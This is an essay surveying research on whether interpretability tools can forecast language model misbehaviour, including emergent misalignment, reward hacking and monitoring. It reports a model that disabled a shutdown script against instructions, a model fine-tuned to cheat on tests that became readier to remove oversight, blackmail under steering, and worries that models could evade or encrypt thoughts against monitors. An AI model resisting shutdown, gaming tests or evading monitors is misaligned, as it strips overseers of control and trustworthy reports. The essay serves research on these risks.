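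Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. These steering results seem solid, but they show how an altered model behaves. A feature can help forecast failures in an unaltered model only if its strength without steering is informative about that model.

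### A signal at 5% bad data

Wang and colleagues trained separate models on 6,000 examples each, varying the share of bad data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, both for insecure code and for subtly wrong health advice. The behavioural test still found 0% misalignment at that point. It first detected misalignment at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

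The result is often described as an early warning. "Early" here means at a smaller share of bad data, not at an earlier date. The models trained on 5% bad data scored zero for misalignment, and the paper doesn't show that they misbehaved later. The warning was correct about the data, since more of the same data did cause misalignment, but it may have been a false alarm about those particular models.

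The team also didn't set an alarm threshold in advance, and it had found the feature in models trained on the same kinds of bad data. The feature perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones, but only among the models the team analysed. The steering step makes it unlikely that the feature matched misalignment by chance, but it doesn't show how the feature would respond to a different fault.

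In another experiment in the paper, the team trained GPT-4o on solutions that cheat on programming tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 prompts, but the toxic persona feature was stronger than in a model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more likely to remove safety oversight and to answer confidently when it lacked the tools it needed. This is the best evidence that the feature can indicate problems beyond the original fault. However, the team ran those tests because it suspected subtler harm from cheating, so this wasn't a forecast either.

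The other experiment used answers written by people. Some of the resulting models gave malicious answers as they became incoherent, while the toxic persona feature's activation stayed fairly low. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, which is plausible, but a developer who relied on the feature would have had no warning.

### Whether a better behavioural test would have caught it

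The comparison favours the feature because its strength can rise by any amount, while the behavioural score counts only answers marked 4 or higher. The average mark would be a fairer comparison. The probability that the model gives to a fixed malicious answer would also be fairer, since it can increase long before the model writes one.

The size of the test matters too. By the $3/n$ rule, 44 attempts without misbehavior only put its rate below about 7%, while 4,400 would put it below about 0.07%. The team doesn't report a test that large for the models trained on 5% bad data, so nobody knows whether they misbehaved occasionally.

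Some evidence suggests that a better-chosen test would have helped. When the team used a broader set of 179 prompts, the score for writing vulnerable code rose above its normal level at a smaller share of bad data than the scores for broad misbehaviour did. Asking the model to write code therefore gave an earlier sign than asking what it would do as ruler of the world.

A developer could also read the training data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A security expert should recognise insecure code, but might well miss subtly wrong health advice. The feature seems most likely to help with data whose faults are subtle, although nobody has measured its advantage over a careful reviewer.

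Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could detect it readily, and the fine-tuning was short. They also ranked features by their change on the training examples, without the behavioural test. The toxic persona feature came 58th, and three features related to sarcasm came between 45th and 73rd. Someone reading the descriptions of the top 100 features might have become suspicious, but would have had to decide which ones mattered, and the agents in AuditBench often failed at that kind of task.

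### Alarms during training and before it

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether an alarm goes off during training before misalignment reaches a rate of 6%. The test covered 36 runs that were not used to build the alarm. In 24 of them, the alarm went off and misalignment reached the 6% threshold. The alarm came before the threshold was reached in 4 of these runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, and the median was zero.

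The alarm was fairly accurate, with false positives at 2.0% of the checkpoints where misalignment was still below the limit. All five false positives came in runs that later crossed the limit. But the alarm typically gave no advance warning, so it detected misalignment rather than forecasting it. It could still save money if reading activations is cheaper than generating and grading answers.

Frequent behavioural tests may be enough to catch failures early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports tests of copies of a model saved every five steps during 40 steps of training on insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. A developer could therefore stop at the last safe copy and lose little of that learning, without looking inside the model, but only if she already has a test for the failure.

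Internal signals can also precede a visible failure by only seconds. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) finds that activations often reveal cheating while a model is still writing, even when the text so far looks harmless. A monitor that reads only finished answers can't intervene at that stage. Early detection helps a system that has to stop a response, but it does little to predict the model's behavior over the longer term.

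Forecasts made before training would be more valuable. Wang and colleagues measured how much steering with the toxic persona feature improved the original model's predictions of each dataset, then used that number to tell bad advice from good. Their average precision, which is the share of flagged items that are bad, averaged over different thresholds, was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 examples (1 is perfect). The method needs no fine-tuned model, but the feature came from models that were already misaligned.

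*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids that objection by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares them with matched random directions. Because the persona directions are extracted first, they are a possible cause of the misalignment rather than a description of it made after the fact.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) defines the prediction more strictly. Each forecast is about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will cause a statistically significant increase in a failure, beyond the drift that harmless training causes. Training the model then shows whether the forecast was right. Adding the forecasting signals to a classifier that reads the data helped it find harmful examples, including some that OpenAI's filter missed. Using the signals to edit real training data often improved the model's answers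 to multiple-choice questions about misalignment, but it was unclear whether its behaviour improved.

### From a known mechanism to a prediction of errors

Persona features are a sign that something has gone wrong in training. Researchers can make a different kind of forecast from a task the model does well. If they know how the model gets familiar questions right, they can check whether it uses the same method on an unfamiliar one.

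Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on five tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. One was indirect object identification, the earlier task about Mary and John, in which the second name appears twice. According to the accepted account, the model finds the position of the repeated name and then outputs the other name.

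The team located this position signal by searching for a small set of directions in the activations. Copying the values along these directions from one prompt to another should change the answer as the account predicts. If the values come from a prompt in which the first name is repeated, for example, the answer should change from "Mary" to "John". To judge an unfamiliar prompt, the researchers then used a procedure they call counterfactual simulation:

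1. Run the model on the new prompt and save its values along the position directions.
2. Insert those values into $k$ familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the altered model gives the answer that the account predicts.

The score is

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i^{*}\right]$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the altered model's answer to familiar prompt $i$ and $y_i^{*}$ is the predicted answer. If 19 of 20 answers match, the score is 0.95, and the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the position properly.

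The unfamiliar prompts changed something that shouldn't matter, such as the language of the names. The team tuned its methods only on familiar data, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the new results. The table gives AUC scores for some of these tests. The confidence column uses the probability the model assigned to its own output and shows the best of four versions. The ordinary probe reads the activation at the prompt's last token and learns from labelled right and wrong answers.

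| Task and change | Counterfactual simulation | Confidence | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, Chinese names | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| Is a price within a range, new currency | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| Country of a city, examples all from one country | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| Country of a city, prompt in another language | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.808 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting extra option | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |
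| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.860 | 0.931 | 0.830 |

Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings. On familiar data, the ordinary probe beat it on three of the five tasks. The advantage of counterfactual simulation is therefore that it still performs well when the data change, which researchers had hoped SAE probes would do in the tests on harmful requests.

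Part of the gain came from the choice of signal to probe. An ordinary probe's score with Chinese names rose from 0.607 to 0.806 when the team applied it to the position signal.

The pattern is clearest in the city task. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72%. The score for confidence dropped to 0.739, but the score for simulation stayed at 0.931.

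### When the mechanism doesn't help

The method depends on a good account of the task. The exam questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law and share little besides their multiple-choice format. Knowing how the model selects an option doesn't show whether it knows any algebra, so the method did only slightly better than confidence on questions with a distracting option, and slightly worse on familiar questions.

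The researchers also have to choose the right step in the mechanism. Some signals in early layers strongly influenced the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. The search assumes that the signal lies along straight directions in the activations, and each prediction requires $k$ extra runs of the model. The team skipped the 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

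A more basic problem is that the method often works best on tasks where errors are easy to find without it. Anyone who can state the rule for indirect objects or price ranges can write a few lines of code that compute the right answer and compare it with the model's. The city task is more persuasive, because checking those answers requires a list of cities and countries. Predicting errors would be most useful for questions whose answers are hard to establish, but researchers seldom have a full account of how a model handles those.

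### Guessing a model's rule from its attention

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made forecasts about whole models. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was consistent with two rules:

- **Equal count.** The string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting.** The counts are equal, and no point in the string has more closing brackets before it than opening ones.

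"(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither, so a model can learn either rule and still be almost perfect on strings like those in its training data. The rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which the training data did not include.

Using only familiar strings, the team looked for attention heads that pick out where a string breaks the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the rule on the new strings. Of the models that did so, 68% had such a head.

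The table gives AUC scores for predicting whether a held-out model follows the nesting rule. The baseline predicted this from the training settings alone, such as the number of layers.

| Information used | Settings seen before | Settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

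Someone with records of similar models would do better to ignore the attention heads. For models with new settings, those records are almost useless, but the internal evidence still helps. New settings are probably the more realistic case for a developer building a new kind of model, but the results in the right-hand column come from only six groups of 30 models.

The comparison omits the strongest alternative, which is to test the model directly on ")(". The method requires a researcher to know both rules, and anyone who knows both can easily write a string that separates them. The method is also limited to the rules its users have in mind. On the new strings, eighteen one-layer models followed a third rule based on the first bracket. Because these models had no nesting heads, an analyst would have wrongly predicted that they followed the equal-count rule.

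Li and colleagues also found that a head can predict whether a model follows a rule even if the head doesn't carry out that rule. When they flattened the attention of models with one common type of nesting head, the models followed the nesting rule more closely. In a second experiment, on 79 models that turn English sentences into questions, a similar head predicted rule-following with an AUC of 0.76, but disabling it changed almost nothing.

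This is hard to reconcile with the conclusion of Huang and colleagues that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The findings may differ because Li and colleagues compared many models trained on one task, while Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to one model. Across many models, a side effect of learning a rule can be as informative as the mechanism that implements the rule. An auditor usually has only one model, so she can't count on finding such side effects.

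In all of these forecasts, the researchers had already described the possible outcomes. Lee and colleagues also want researchers to use interpretability to identify possible failures that existing tests don't cover, so that people can write harder tests for a particular model. Li and colleagues cite one example, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who studied the attention patterns behind a counting task, inferred a specific way for the model to fail, and built a "visual illusion" to cause that failure. Such a prediction is easy to check, because the tester only has to run the unaltered model on the new input.

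## Whether an explanation must beat simpler methods

In many cases so far, a tester could do about as well without explaining the model, by reading its output, editing a prompt or having a language model judge the text. Some researchers think an explanation that doesn't outperform simpler methods in a fair comparison probably reveals nothing important. Others think such comparisons favor tools that raise a score and leave too little support for research into how models work. A few doubt that anyone will ever explain a large model in detail.

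### The case for a contest

Sam Marks wants interpretability researchers to use their findings on tasks whose goals don't mention interpretability, such as making a model more honest rather than finding its honesty circuit. If a finding lets someone beat the best alternatives at such a task, it is probably real and probably matters. Marks proposes this test because a finding may be an illusion, like a convincing heatmap of a network with random weights, or it may be true but useless. Researchers can guard against illusions they already know about, but they often make a new kind of claim before anyone has worked out how to check it.

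Marks allows the task to be artificial and asks only that interpretability win a "fair fight", in which every method gets the same data and the same access to the model. It doesn't have to beat methods that are also allowed to collect new data. He compares interpretability to neuroscience, which has made many true discoveries but, as far as he knows, has not yet produced a truth serum that works better than alcohol.

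Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call work actionable if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, towards a goal outside interpretability. They grade it on concreteness (how exactly it specifies the action) and validation (how well anyone has tested that the action helps). An early account of how MLP blocks store facts scored low on both, but researchers later used it to build methods for editing facts in a model, which score high on both. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work can take time to become useful, and they don't require every paper to be actionable immediately.

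They want methods that change a model's output to be compared with prompting and fine-tuning. They call comparing interpretability methods only with one another "grading on a curve". They found that even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

However, actionable work need not contain a measurable claim about behaviour. One of the cited success stories is a study that extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. That is a real achievement, but it doesn't predict how often AlphaZero will behave in a given way.

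Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published the most influential version of the argument, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main aim. It now starts from a safety goal, chooses a "proxy task" on current models that would show progress towards that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The team regrets spending much of 2024 judging sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced activations with few features, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful.

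In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's visible reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team ended the investigation there, without examining the model's activations. Confusion may not explain the behaviour in every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

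In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore hopes to establish whether a model meant harm in a particular incident, but doesn't expect to prove that a model is safe. Although it strongly advocates measurement, it expects to get precise figures mainly by testing what an explanation predicts, rather than from the explanation itself.

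### The case for understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compares behavioural testing to debugging code with print statements, where the programmer learns a little from each run, and interpretability to using a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly and can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones, and argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when a new system will break it.

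Gao also wants to measure explanations, but he would test them against the model, while Marks would test them against a rival method. One of Gao's tests replaces a model's activations with values simulated from the explanations and checks whether the model still performs as well. He admits that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

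The blogger Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) that DeepMind's compromise combines the disadvantages of both approaches. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, then have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. Projects survive if they raise a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. His example is the natural language autoencoder. Users can't trace its statements to any part of the activation, so it provides little understanding. It can also describe thoughts the model never had, so it may not be a good monitor either.

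This is a reasonable worry about incentives, but DeepMind's standard is looser than he suggests. The team considers baselines crucial when the contribution is a new method, but for an insight it is enough to make a non-trivial prediction and confirm it. In one project the team supervised, researchers suspected that training a model to reason mainly teaches it when to use behaviors it already has, such as stopping to reconsider. They had the original model write the answers and used the trained one only to tell it when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance, which supports the hypothesis even though the combination is less practical than running the trained model alone.

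Academic publishing also seems to reward new methods more than practical results. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability papers can be accepted for a novel method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

A better objection to the pragmatic programme is that nobody can tell in advance which research will become useful. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of a theory before inventing it. Another replies that most progress comes from modest, incremental work. Nanda's team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team's favourite example of success supports the objection. According to Google DeepMind, Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began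 when researchers wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. They weren't aiming for a particular score, and the work became part of a safety audit only later.

### Interpretation as part of evaluation

Lee and colleagues are less concerned with whether an explanation beats simpler methods. They think an explanation can be part of a model's evaluation if it is falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in its training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the output masculine could represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which wouldn't. Both readings fit such data equally well. Only new inputs, such as a sentence about a man with another job, can show which is right.

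They grade four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets all three. Concept bottleneck models, one of the four families, first predict human-defined concepts and then base their answers on those concepts.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
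| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The grades are broad judgements about whole families, and individual studies can do better than their family's grade. Li and colleagues, for instance, used attention patterns to make falsifiable predictions, many of which came true.

None of the three standards involves a comparison with other methods. An explanation could therefore satisfy all of them even if an auditor could have learned the same thing from a few more test questions. In the translation example, she could submit sentences about women doctors and count the masculine translations. The neuron would help her most if she hadn't thought of gender.

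### Doubts about the whole project

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has been sceptical of interpretability for years. He left it out of a research agenda he helped write in 2021, and in 2025 he and Laura Hiscott published the article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he calls DeepMind's disappointment "entirely foreseeable" and partly blames the field's deference to a few admired researchers.

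Another sceptic, commenting on Gao's essay, asks what full understanding could mean, since no person can hold all the detail that a large model has absorbed from the world. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of any answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than before, the critic sees little reason to call it ambitious. Even that goal is hard to reach, partly because when researchers ablate one component, others compensate for it. The critic still wants some researchers to pursue Gao's programme, since it may produce new tools that also work on very different systems.

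One participant in an earlier debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, holds a milder version of this scepticism. They think the work is far from useful and explains too little of what models do, but they don't rule out that the young field will slowly become useful.

It is unclear whether any task requires mechanistic methods, which explain a model through its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that probes, attribution and other simpler interpretability methods can sometimes replace mechanistic analysis. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives without much extra effort.

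Zhang and colleagues describe many successful applications, including fewer needless refusals and less gender bias, but success alone doesn't show that a simpler method would have failed. One study in their survey comes closer to showing this. The researchers found that about 4% of a model's attention heads contributed strongly to flattery, and they fine-tuned only those heads. This reduced flattery and preserved the model's general reasoning better than ordinary fine-tuning did. To show that the method was indispensable, the researchers would also have to beat every other reasonable approach, such as better training data, and someone could still invent a simpler one later. That standard is very demanding, and a tool can be worth using without meeting it.

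### Whether a cheaper answer counts as new

In Marks's fair fight, a method that needs less data can win when data are limited. Orgad and colleagues also count lower monitoring costs as a practical gain. By these standards, Google's probes for cyberattack requests are a clear success, even though a language model can make the same judgement. But the probes' lower cost is irrelevant to whether explanations reveal things that tests can't.

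Both are reasonable, but they answer different questions. A safety team with a fixed budget can examine more models if each check costs less, and may find faults it would otherwise have missed. For that team, a large enough saving has much the same effect as a new ability. A regulator deciding whether a company must grant access to a model's internals might reach another conclusion, because the company could offer to pay for more tests instead.

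Gao's debugger analogy is also partly a claim about saving effort, since patient use of print statements can find many of the same faults. Researchers could test it by giving two teams the same misbehaving model and the same total budget, including the cost of building any tools, and letting only one team see the model's internals. If the team with access reached the right diagnosis much sooner across many models, people who see little value in getting the same answers with less effort would have good reason to reconsider. If the team without access usually kept up, Gao would have to rely on his argument about future systems. People who accept only the strong reading would instead want a correct prediction that the team without access couldn't have made even with unlimited runs.

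### Whether independent evidence has value of its own

Google DeepMind's team says one advantage of interpretability is "decorrelated evidence", meaning evidence that is wrong in different cases from other evidence. A tool that provides such evidence can be useful even if it is less accurate than the test it supplements.

Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of models with a hidden fault and a white-box test misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, both tests will miss only $0.2 \times 0.4 = 8\%$ of the faulty models. More generally, if the two miss rates are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the correlation between the misses is $\rho$, then

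$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, the tests together miss about 14%. At the highest possible correlation, about 0.61, the white-box test misses every model that the behavioural test misses, so adding it leaves the miss rate at 20%.

Adding a white-box test to a behavioural test also adds false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of sound models, independently of the other, an auditor who follows up every flag will investigate almost 10% of sound models. She could instead use only the behavioural test and make it stricter until it raised that many false alarms, and it would then miss fewer faults than before. Adding the white-box test has to catch more faults than this, and ideally more than adding a second behavioural test of a different design.

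Looking inside a model doesn't guarantee that a test's errors will be independent of those of behavioural tests. In CHIVE, the interpretability tools added nothing beyond the transcript, though in *Pando* relevance patching did add something beyond the recorded decisions. Researchers could check for independence in a particular use by running both kinds of test on the same models with planted faults and counting the faults that both miss. If the white-box test regularly caught faults that the behavioural tests missed, with no more false alarms, people who ask only which tool is more accurate should accept that the white-box test adds something. If both tests mostly missed the same faults, the argument from independence would fail for that pair of tests.

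A result like that might not carry over to a model that is trying to hide something. Google DeepMind's team notes that developers can test many safeguards by having a model try to get around them. Developers have no equally robust way to test a whole safeguard that includes an interpretability tool, because the tool depends on how the model happens to represent things internally. A commenter on Gao's essay shares Dubach's worry that training against a tool teaches models to evade it.

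### Whether models will see through behavioural tests

Nanda's team expects that making tests more realistic will help for a while and then probably stop working. Models can recognise text written by a language model, which the team thinks rules out most of the easy ways to produce tests. Steering has different weaknesses, so it could keep tests informative after added realism stops helping. If that is right, white-box access becomes more valuable as models improve, regardless of what current comparisons show.

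Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 4.5 is the main evidence, but it is harder to interpret because the rate of misbehaviour depends on which steering direction the researchers use. According to Google DeepMind, several directions removed all of the model's remarks about being tested without leading it to blackmail anyone. Nanda's team warns against choosing a direction based on the misbehaviour it produces, since the resulting rate would then partly reflect that choice.

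Developers could find out who is right by comparing, for each new model, how often some misbehaviour occurs in ordinary tests, in steered tests and in records of real use. If the gap between ordinary tests and real use grew with each generation while steered tests stayed close to real use, the case for behavioural testing would weaken. If tests built from real tasks kept predicting real use well, the case for steering would weaken. Minor faults would suit this comparison better than catastrophic ones, which should be too rare in real use to count.

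A second weakness of black-box methods is that some rely on the model reasoning in readable English, as Gemini did, which made the shutdown investigation easy. Google DeepMind's team thinks developers will probably move to models that reason in lists of numbers, which hold more information than words. Testers would then lose one of their best simple methods, reading the model's reasoning, and might need something like a natural language autoencoder to replace it. One commenter on Gao's essay worries that a very capable model could also defeat many white-box tools for reading activations by encrypting its thoughts.

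### Immature tools or a lasting limit

If current tools are merely immature, their failures in *Pando* and CHIVE are weak evidence of what interpretability can eventually do. Orgad and colleagues argue that it is too early to dismiss the field, because the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years. Gao points to progress on circuits. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP blocks unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison favours the new method. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models.

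Google DeepMind's team sees signs of a more lasting limit. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and larger ones keep finding concepts in what smaller ones failed to reconstruct. The team suspects that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but very little on the rules of thumb. If so, explanations will often show why a model tends to do something but seldom predict exactly how frequently it will.

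Models that reason at length make the task harder. A model with 50 layers can take about 100 sequential steps to produce one token, but about 100,000 over 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Most current tools examine how a model produces a single token. The team thinks the problem is solvable but doesn't yet know how to trace such a long computation from start to finish.

Gao names a milestone that could help settle the argument: a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018. If people could explain its features in writing, replace its activations with values simulated from those explanations and lose almost no performance, sceptics could no longer say that even a small language model contains too much detail to explain. They could still doubt that the method would work on a model thousands of times larger, so it would matter how quickly the explanations grew with model size.

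The evidence that should change the optimists' minds is harder to identify. One defender of ambitious work, commenting on Gao's essay, calls a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI systems. Almost no result from the next year or two could refute the claim that a programme is promising in this sense. The optimists would make a stronger case if they named in advance the intermediate scores they expect and when they expect them, such as a score above zero on one of Gao's strictest tests by a given date.

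The pragmatists' negative results are easier to revisit, because anyone with a new tool can run it on CHIVE's claims. Results from models trained to predict themselves suggest that there is room for improvement on those claims. If new tools that examine weights or circuits did better, the earlier failures would look like the result of immature tools. If several generations of them added nothing, even optimists should start to suspect a lasting limit, at least for questions that a tester can answer by editing a prompt.
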